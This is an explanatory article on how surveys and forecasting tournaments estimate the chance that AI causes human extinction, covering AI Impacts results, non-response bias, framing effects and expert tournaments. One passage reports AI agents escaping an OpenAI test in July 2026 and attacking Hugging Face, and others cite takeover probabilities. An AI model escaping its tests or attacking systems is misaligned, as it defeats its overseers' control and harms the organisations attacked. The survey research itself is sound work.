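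The survey has too many questions for one person to reasonably answer, so AI Impacts shows most of them to a random 5 to 50% of participants. Because the group that sees each question is random, its views should roughly match those of all participants.

Each participant sees one of three versions of the question about extinction. In the general version, they estimate the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version adds a limit of 100 years, and another specifies human inability to control AI as the cause. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the other.

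### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

AI Impacts also asks every participant a broader question, which it has used since 2016. Participants assume that HLMI will exist at some point, consider its overall effect on humanity in the long run, and divide 100% among five outcomes. The answer in this table is invented.

| Outcome | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) | 25% |
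| On balance good | 35% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 12% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 8% |

The researcher in this example is an optimist overall, giving 60% to good outcomes and 20% to bad ones, but she also gives 8% to something like extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, 68.3% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all participants (0.683 × 0.48, or 33%) were, like her, optimists who saw a serious chance of disaster. AI Impacts concluded that few researchers are confident optimists or pessimists.

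If calling the outcome a coin toss means that AI is as likely to go badly as to go well, at least 68% of the participants in 2023 disagreed. The other 32% includes both those who thought good and bad outcomes equally likely and those who thought bad outcomes more likely.

The figures for "extremely bad" outcomes are conditional on HLMI, and they cover more than extinction, which is only an example.

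A survey that asks people to pick a single outcome loses most of this information. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers what long-term effect they expected AI to have on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is the share of researchers who chose that answer, not the probability of that outcome. The researcher in the table would presumably have chosen "fairly good", and the survey would not have recorded her 8%.

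### Results from 2016 to 2024

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013, before the AI Impacts surveys, in which experts saw about a one in three chance that the arrival of highly capable machines would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That figure combines two outcomes, so it can't be compared with the AI Impacts figures for extremely bad outcomes alone. In 2019 another team surveyed 296 researchers who had presented work at ICML or NeurIPS. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes them as optimistic about how AI would affect humanity.

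The table gives the main results of the four AI Impacts rounds. The last column is the year by which researchers, taken together, thought HLMI had a 50% chance of existing.

| Round | Participants | Median probability of disaster | HLMI as likely as not by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (five-outcome question) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% on two questions, 10% on one | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% on three questions, 10% on one | 2047 |
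| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% (general version of the extinction question) | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the last round in September 2026. It had about 1,200 fewer participants than the group's own 2023 round, so the announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is wrong to call it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a detailed account of the results. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, or 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

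On the general version of the extinction question, the median was double that of a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of participants gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. According to Hanania, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, so the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 25%. At most 26% of participants put the chance of extinction or disempowerment as high as a coin toss, and the true share is probably much lower, because the 26% includes everyone who answered 25%, 30% or 40%.

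Because the median doubled, the change since 2023 looks larger than it was. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to move in jumps. It goes from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version of the extinction question, and 51% in 2024 for the three versions together, so it rose by at most ten percentage points.

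The share of very worried researchers seems to have grown faster, but this comparison is less reliable. According to the 2023 paper, as quoted by VentureBeat, one in ten participants gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes "in the range of human extinction". The 2024 figure was 26%. The quoted wording suggests that the earlier figure comes from the five-outcome question, which drew fewer high answers than the extinction question, so some of the increase is probably due to the change of question.

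The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They predate July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that the attack intensified the debate about AI risk, and Irving made his coin-toss remark two months later. Some of the gap between his 50% and the researchers' 10% may therefore reflect events between the survey and his remark, but only a new round of the survey could measure how much.

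A researcher can also think disaster is fairly likely and still worry more about other things. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% of participants said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, though the other 97% could easily include people who give extinction a 10% chance.

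The participants also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which worldwide pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. They agreed more about AI safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

### What "38% to 51%" means

In the best-known result of the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of participants gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The larger figures are shares of researchers, but people who remember only those figures may mistake them for the estimated chance of extinction, which would then be close to a coin toss.

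The range comes from four separate questions AI Impacts asked about disaster, not from a margin of error. According to the breakdown IFLScience quotes, the share of participants who gave at least a 10% chance was 38% on the five-outcome question and between 41.2% and 51.4% on the three versions of the extinction question. On all but one question, most participants gave less than 10%.

VentureBeat reported that roughly half of the participants gave *more* than a 10% chance. The difference between "more than 10%" and "at least 10%" matters because 10% is a common answer. Over half gave at least 10% on only one version of the question, and the median there was exactly 10%, so no more than half can have given a higher number. IFLScience made a different mistake and called the median a mean. The mean in 2024 was nearly twice as high as the median.

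In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restates the 2024 result, saying that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". He leaves out disempowerment and adds a condition that AI Impacts did not include.

Grace accepts that simplifying the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Her team included disempowerment because it wanted to count any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, but the answers don't show how much of each person's probability was for extinction itself. She suspects it was a small part, because some participants commented on other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

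### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Only 15% of the invited researchers responded. If worried researchers were more willing to take part, the results would exaggerate how worried the profession is, a problem called non-response bias. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey and would have given different answers if they had.

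Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises related doubts about the 2023 round. In it, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The article also links AI Impacts to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat comparable to nuclear war. Critics of the movement think this focus distracts people from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

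Grace's reply first notes that people who started the survey skipped very few questions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped question. Critics may have thought that most participants avoided the subject of extinction because only about a quarter answered the version with a 100-year limit. The other three quarters had received one of the other versions.

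Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. Grace also works out the worst case, in which the 5% who left and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried people of all. The true median would then be the answer at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was still 5%.

She also has a partial answer to Dietterich, because half of the participants considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Comparing their later answers with those of the other half would directly test whether mentioning extinction early makes people more worried.

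Grace says that about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any. About 15% of the invited researchers took part. If they were the remaining 85% of those who looked, then about 18% of the invited researchers looked at the questions and 82% never did. So the questions can't have put off most of the researchers who didn't take part. Those who never looked could have reacted only to the invitation, the names on it or the earlier surveys it linked to.

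AI Impacts has some evidence that the names on an invitation make little difference. In 2022 it sent invitations with various combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some with no logos. Between 8 and 9% of people responded to each combination before reminders. Grace warns that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

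She thinks people who work on AI safety probably do respond more often, but are too few to matter much. Only 10.3% of participants said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Even if they all gave the highest probabilities, leaving them out would move the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was 5%.

Her best evidence comes from the participants who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Worry about AI risk is unlikely to have led them to spend fifteen minutes on a survey, and their median was also 5%.

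This makes it hard to believe that committed activists produced the median, but it doesn't rule out bias from skeptics declining to take part. A researcher who has thought about extinction by AI and finds the idea silly may refuse to participate to avoid giving it publicity. Leaving out the worried participants would not correct for his absence. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave people who didn't want to take part a way to explain why, and two of the twelve who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are too few to show how common this is.

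Calculating how unequal the response rates would have to be makes it easier to judge how much such bias could matter. Suppose 40% of participants give at least a 10% chance of disaster, roughly as in 2023, and 15% of the invited researchers respond. These worried participants then make up 6% of everyone invited, and the other participants make up 9%. The table shows the response rates that would produce this result for different true shares of worried researchers.

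| True share who would give at least 10% | Response rate among them | Response rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 13% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% |

Christiano, who also commented under Grace's post, guessed that a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. By this calculation, one group would have to be about one and a half times as likely to respond as the other. That is plausible, since AI Impacts found a difference nearly as large for women, who responded at about 66% of the general rate. For the true share to be only 10%, worried researchers would have to be six times as likely to respond as their colleagues, which is hard to believe when the invitation doesn't mention risk. So the survey is good evidence that a substantial minority of AI researchers gives at least a 10% chance of disaster, but not that the minority is 40% rather than 30%.

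Some of the response bias may have made the survey's estimates of risk too low. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the usual rate, and those who responded gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. More responses from this group would probably have raised those estimates slightly. Women who took part tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but women made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited.

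Grace's defence applies most clearly to the 2023 median, and less to the mean, which a few very worried people can raise. The response rate also fell, from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so a change in who took part could explain some of the rise in the median. Suppose 45 of every 100 participants gave at least 10% in 2023. If the number of participants in that group then fell by 24% and the number of others by 40%, the group's share would rise to 51% without anyone changing their mind. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the researchers also moved their forecasts for HLMI five years closer, which suggests that some of them had revised their views.

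People who had hardly thought about the risk gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%, so the figure can't depend much on careful study. Grace says that the people who had thought about it most gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so reflection doesn't seem to remove the worry. But she regards all the figures as rough estimates, useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

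### How the answers depend on the group

Even without non-response bias, a survey describes only the group it covers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, answered a survey and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%.

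This survey asked about nearly the same outcome as the AI Impacts survey, but its median was 25%, compared with 10% in December 2024, so the odds were three times as high. The contrast is sharper because this survey set a deadline, while the AI Impacts median was for disaster at any time. Fourteen months of AI progress between the two surveys may explain some of the difference. Most of it probably comes from who was surveyed, since people who think the risk is tiny have little reason to make a career of reducing it or to attend a summit about it.

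These 59 people's answers deserve weight because they know the arguments about AI risk far better than a typical conference author. But they also chose their work partly because they found those arguments convincing, and the survey can't separate the effect of those earlier opinions from what they have learned since. Even so, a person who gives disaster a 50% chance is well above the 25% at the middle of this worried group.

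*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports answers from 44 people, about 38% of those invited, which is more than twice the AI Impacts response rate in 2023. It still warns against strong conclusions, because people's views may have affected whether they answered and because the overall figures leave out many caveats that respondents attached.

Surveys of AI researchers more generally may have the opposite selection bias. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who expect AI to achieve little, or to do great harm, are presumably less likely to spend their careers developing it. The AI Impacts survey can't correct for this because it covers only people who publish AI research.

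The survey probably also covers too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the organisers suspect this because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Their staff may know more than other researchers about what the next systems can do, but they also have more to gain from them, so it is unclear whether including more of them would raise or lower the median. In 2023, industry and university participants both had medians of at least 5%.

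Some experts refuse to give a number. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk between 60 and 80%. Others called it low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and still others said too little is known to estimate it. A median can't include people who give no figure. Almost everyone who starts the AI Impacts survey does give one, but researchers who think the question has no meaningful answer may be among the many who never start.

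## How wording and answer format change the answer

The researchers who do give a figure might have given a different one if AI Impacts had asked differently. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the way a question is asked changes people's answers, even though its substance is the same or nearly so. Many people have no settled p(doom) until someone asks, so they may take hints from the question about what a sensible answer is.

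The best way to measure a framing effect is to give randomly assigned groups different versions of a question, as AI Impacts does, because a large gap between their answers must then come from the wording. Comparing separate surveys gives weaker evidence, because the participants and dates also differ.

### Three questions about extinction

The table compares the 2023 results for the three versions of the AI Impacts question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

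| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Limiting the question to the next hundred years lowered the mean risk estimate from 16.2% to 14.4%, as a shorter period should. If the two groups held the same views, they expected almost nine-tenths of the risk to fall within that period.

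The median answer to the question about losing control of AI was twice as high as the median for the general question about AI advances causing extinction. It should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Each participant saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between two random groups, not within any one person's answers.

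The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Grace suggested then that the difference might be an accident, since different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. This explains the medians well, since the shares giving at least 10% in 2023 were 47% and 51%, just below and just above half.

It explains the means less well. With groups of this size, chance differences in who receives which version usually produce a gap of about one percentage point between the means. A gap of 3.2 points would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 groups were much smaller, with 149 and 162 answers, but their means differed in the same direction, at 15.7% and 20.5%. The wording therefore probably affected the answers, but by far less than the doubled median suggests.

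People sometimes find a specific story more likely than a vaguer claim that includes it, because the details make it easier to picture. Mentioning a loss of control may have had this effect on researchers who would not otherwise have thought of it. The wording is also slightly ambiguous, so some participants may have assumed the loss of control and estimated how likely it would be to cause extinction. That conditional probability could reasonably be higher than the answer to the general question.

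Some changes of wording make little difference. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, half of the participants saw an extra example, about bias in AI models, in a question on how much society should prioritise AI safety research. They gave practically the same answers as those who didn't see it.

### Tasks, jobs and dates

AI Impacts found much larger framing effects when it asked about dates. It defines HLMI as the point when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and it also asks about the "full automation of labour", defined the same way but for every occupation. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly.

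In 2023 the combined forecast of 1,714 participants gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast of 774 participants gave full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't peculiar to one group of participants.

Grace and her co-authors don't know the cause, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. And before the question about labour, participants predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date for all jobs.

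Participants may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, although both questions told them to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it. This instruction is easy to miss. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the labour forecast as requiring economic deployment, which the question expressly excluded.

Any p(doom) with a deadline depends on which question is used to forecast AI's arrival. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of disaster if advanced AI arrives, and expects any disaster to follow soon afterwards. Her probability of disaster by 2100 is above 10% if she uses the HLMI forecast, which puts the chance of arrival by then above 50%. It falls below 10% if she uses the forecast for full automation, which puts that chance below 50%.

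Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability, even when the definition is the same. AI Impacts asked a random half of its participants in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It asked the other half for the probability that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The participants who named years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, or about 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

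Nobody knows which format gives the more accurate forecast. Participants may have taken the dates in the second version as a sign that forty years was a normal length of time to consider. About 200 of some 2,750 participants also struggled with the format, giving probabilities that fell as the period grew longer, even though an event can't be less likely to happen within twenty years than within ten. AI Impacts discarded those answers.

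Changes over time are easier to trust than the dates, provided that the question stays the same. Participants who named years expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, and the difference was larger than chance could plausibly explain. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Whichever format a reader believes, they can therefore conclude that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner.

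### One chance in how many?

The largest framing effect in this field concerns small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of catastrophes. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI.

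In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to fill in "1-in-X" for each risk. The median for extinction from all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The estimates for AI fell by a factor of nearly a million, which would turn 2% into one in tens of millions.

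The lower answer is hard to believe too. It makes human extinction fifty times less likely than the lightning death in the example. Spread over the rest of the century, it comes to less than one chance in a billion per year. Mammal species typically last roughly a million years, so humans would have to be about a thousand times safer than an ordinary mammal species, even with nuclear weapons and AI. The participants may simply have judged extinction to be much rarer than the rare events they had just read about, and written down a very large number for the odds against it.

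The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Readers of the announcement disagreed about this. One thought the form alone would have a large effect, because people associate "one in a million" with lotteries and percentages with things like elections. He added that 0.1% feels like a low estimate of the chance of extinction and "1 in a thousand" feels like a high one, though they are equal.

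Another reader expected the examples to matter more than the form and proposed a test. One group would see rare events expressed as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime risk of dying from lightning, and another would see common events in the "1 in X" form, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible, and if only the second group did, the form would be responsible.

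The experiment matters for expert surveys because AI researchers also answer in percentages. A reader asked whether the 2% risk attributed to AI experts might have been "1 in 50,000" if the question had been asked differently. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If experts' estimates fell by a factor of 10,000 instead of nearly a million, 3% would still become about 1 in 330,000.

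In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons for doubting that rounding to whole numbers undermines her results. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. She wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them with those fractions would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

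She also asks what 10% or 50% would mean if 5% really means less than 1%. Many participants gave such figures. It would be odd if they too were trying to express tiny probabilities, and equally odd if the high answers were genuine and only those around 5% were not.

These two arguments work well against the idea that researchers have a tiny number in mind and fail to express it, but less well against the possibility that many have no number in mind. Someone who believes only that extinction is "unlikely but possible" might write 5% on a scale from 0 to 100 and "1 in 100,000" after reading about lightning, and feel that both express the same belief.

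Grace's evidence about people who have thought more about the subject is more relevant to that possibility. If a few examples of rare events could permanently lower people's estimates, those who had thought about the subject for a long time should give lower figures, because they would have come across such examples. In 2023 their median answer to the extinction question was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This is some evidence against a lasting effect, though worry may be what led them to think about the subject.

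She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. Both are good reasons not to replace 5% with one in several million, but AI researchers might still answer differently in the other format. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random group of its participants the "1-in-X" question.

The public's answers differ a good deal even among surveys that use percentages. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people in the United States how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100 and found a median of about 15%, compared with 2% in the survey of college graduates. The surveys sampled different groups, so the wording may not explain the gap. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey was about 1%, so relatively few respondents gave an answer near the median.

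### How many outcomes the question lists

People who divide 100% among several options tend to start by giving each an equal share, and then adjust too little for what they know. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this tendency partition dependence in 2005, because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities. Someone with no opinion would give 50% to a disaster if the only alternative is "no disaster", and 20% if it is one of five outcomes.

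Suppose a person would put the chance of disaster at 10% if the list of options didn't influence her. Her actual answer is a weighted average, with three-quarters of the weight on that 10% and one-quarter on the chance disaster would have if every listed option were equally likely. The table shows how she would answer three questions.

| Options in the question | Equal share for disaster | Her answer |
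|---|---|---|
| Disaster; no disaster | 50% | 20% |
| One kind of disaster; four other outcomes | 20% | 12.5% |
| Three kinds of disaster; two other outcomes | 60% | 22.5% |

Dividing disaster into war, disease and AI takeover can raise the probability that respondents give it, and listing several kinds of good outcome can lower it. Neither change in wording is evidence about how likely a disaster is.

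The AI Impacts results look roughly as partition dependence would predict. In 2023 the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% on the question with five outcomes, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% on the general version of the extinction question. The first figure should logically be higher, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction and disempowerment do, and because participants answering that question assumed that HLMI would exist, which removes one way of avoiding disaster. The inconsistency does not appear in the medians, which were both 5%.

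If equal shares were the only cause, one could calculate their influence. Let w be the weight on the equal share and b the answer people would give without it. Then 9 = 20w + (1 − w)b and 16.2 = 50w + (1 − w)b. Subtracting the first from the second gives 7.2 = 30w, so w is 24% and b is about 5.5%. By this calculation, more than half of each reported mean would come from the number of options.

The 2022 results make that hard to accept. The corresponding means were 14% and 15.7%, which would put the weight at only about 6%. A general habit of mind shouldn't change fourfold in a year. Chance could explain some of the difference, because the 2022 groups were small. Participants may also have understood "extremely bad" differently from "extinction or disempowerment", or answered more carefully when their figures had to add up to 100%. To isolate the effect, an experiment would have to vary only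 the number of outcomes.

The answers for "more or less neutral" outcomes may also reflect a tendency to spread probability evenly across the five options. When AI Impacts divided its participants by region, by industry or university, and by how much they had thought about the subject, the median for this option was 20% in every group. People may instead have chosen 20% because it is a round number, or because they expected good and bad effects to cancel out. Still, 20% seems high for the possibility that machines become better than humans at everything and leave humanity no better or worse off.

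Asking about only two outcomes, such as whether AI will turn out well or badly, pushes people's answers towards 50%, and some who say "fifty-fifty" may just mean "I don't know". The five-outcome question has a similar effect because it lists two good outcomes and two bad ones, which suggests that good and bad are equally likely. Even so, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes more likely. The effect is probably stronger among people who have less information.

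### The audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University in March 2026 gave AI a mean 50.5% chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, about three times the 16.2% from AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares adapted the general question from AI Impacts, but the surveys differed in several ways besides who answered.

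They added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This excludes regulation that some people expect to prevent disaster, so it should raise the estimated risk. The increase could be large. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by human-built systems at 15%, but at about 50% without efforts to prevent it. His condition was stricter, though, because companies free from outside intervention can still take precautions.

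They also replaced free answers with seven bands: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60% (labelled "roughly a coin flip"), 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. To calculate a mean, they counted each answer as the midpoint of its band. Someone who would have written 5%, the median answer among AI researchers, therefore counts as 12.5%, and someone who would have written 0.1% counts as 2.5%.

The seven midpoints average exactly 50%, so an audience that answered at random would probably produce almost the same mean as this one. This audience didn't answer at random, because 61% of participants picked the same band again in a second survey about an hour later, when chance would have produced about 14%. But a mean near 50% on this scale is still poor evidence of a belief in even odds, since indifference between the bands would also produce it.

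The audience was unusual, because they had come to hear Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. This probably affected their answers considerably. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Earlier polls used exactly the same wording, and 70% of American voters agreed in 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Wording therefore can't explain the gaps, although concern about AI may have grown between the surveys.

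The Harvard mean was 34 percentage points higher than the researchers', and at least five things could have contributed: the added condition, the bands, the choice to attend, other differences between the participants and AI researchers, and more than two years of AI progress. Kestin and Soares name all of these and don't claim to know how much each contributed. They could have measured the effects of the condition and the bands by randomly assigning audience members different versions of the question. Because everyone answered the same version, no analysis of the answers can separate the causes.

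The surveys before and after the event used the same question, which makes their results easier to compare. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the arguments and objections with Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people chose a higher band than before, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

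After the event, 65% of participants gave at least 40%. At least half must have given 60% or more, since the median was in that band. So no more than about 15% can have chosen "roughly a coin flip", even though the mean was still fairly close to 50%.

People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% chose a higher band and nobody chose a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts chose a lower band and none chose a higher one, which is too few to show a trend.

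The added condition and the bands were the same both times, so they can't explain the rise. The participants may have found the arguments persuasive. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll, or been swayed by those around them. No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk, and Soares co-wrote the paper about his own event. The bands also make the size of the rise uncertain. A person who went from 59% to 61% is counted as moving from 50% to 70%, while one who went from 41% to 59% is counted as not moving.

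### How to check a question

These steps take a few minutes and need only the questionnaire and the results.

1. Find the exact question and write down its outcome, conditions and deadline. If the report of a survey gives only a headline such as "risk of doom", don't use the number until you have found them.
2. Work out what a person with no opinion would answer. It is 50% if there are two options and 20% for one of five. For bands, average the midpoints. A result close to that figure may say little about what people believe.
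3. Read what participants saw or heard beforehand, including examples, earlier questions and speeches.
4. Put the answer into another form. A 5% chance is 1 in 20, and a 0.01% chance is 1 in 10,000. If the number is your own and you would accept it in one form but not in the other, you haven't settled on a probability yet.
5. Look for a second version of the question that went to a random group. If the narrower version got the higher answer, treat the gap as a minimum estimate of how far wording can move the result.
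6. Check the mean and the share of people above some threshold, as well as the median, which can jump when few answers have changed.
7. Before comparing two surveys, list everything that differs between them. If the list has more than one entry, the gap between their results can't tell you how much any single entry contributed.

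## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Researchers who answer the AI Impacts survey spend about fifteen minutes on it, don't see each other's reasons and gain nothing by being right. People who run forecasting tournaments and expert panels define in advance what would count as a yes, give participants weeks or months to think, and let them read and dispute each other's arguments. They can score the forecasts once they know the outcome, and some pay participants for accuracy.

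A strictly defined forecasting question can exclude events that seem to qualify. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

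Extinction is harder to forecast in a tournament than regulation, because nobody can pay forecasters in 2100 for having been right. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary tournaments work badly for such questions because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Later that year, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on superforecasters, helped run a tournament designed to overcome these problems.

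### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI, and 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and disease. The notice inviting applications, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described planned questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would bring the two groups to an agreed set of good forecasts.

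Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and worked in teams on written explanations. Experts and superforecasters began to exchange arguments only after months of work. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations, so participants had an incentive to persuade other people as well as to be accurate.

For questions about dates after 2030, the organizers used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored higher the closer these predictions came. A participant who gave extinction by AI a 5% chance but predicted a median of 3% among experts and 0.4% among superforecasters would score very well, because the actual medians were 3% and 0.38%. Her own 5% would not affect her score. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this are also accurate about the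 near future, but nobody knows whether they are accurate about the distant future.

These were the median forecasts for AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: over 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
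| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 is more than five times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is about eight times as high. Both groups put both outcomes far below the 50% of a coin toss. Even the experts' 12% for a catastrophe is odds of only about 1 to 7, and humanity would survive in most of those cases.

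Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). By these estimates, roughly one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were low.

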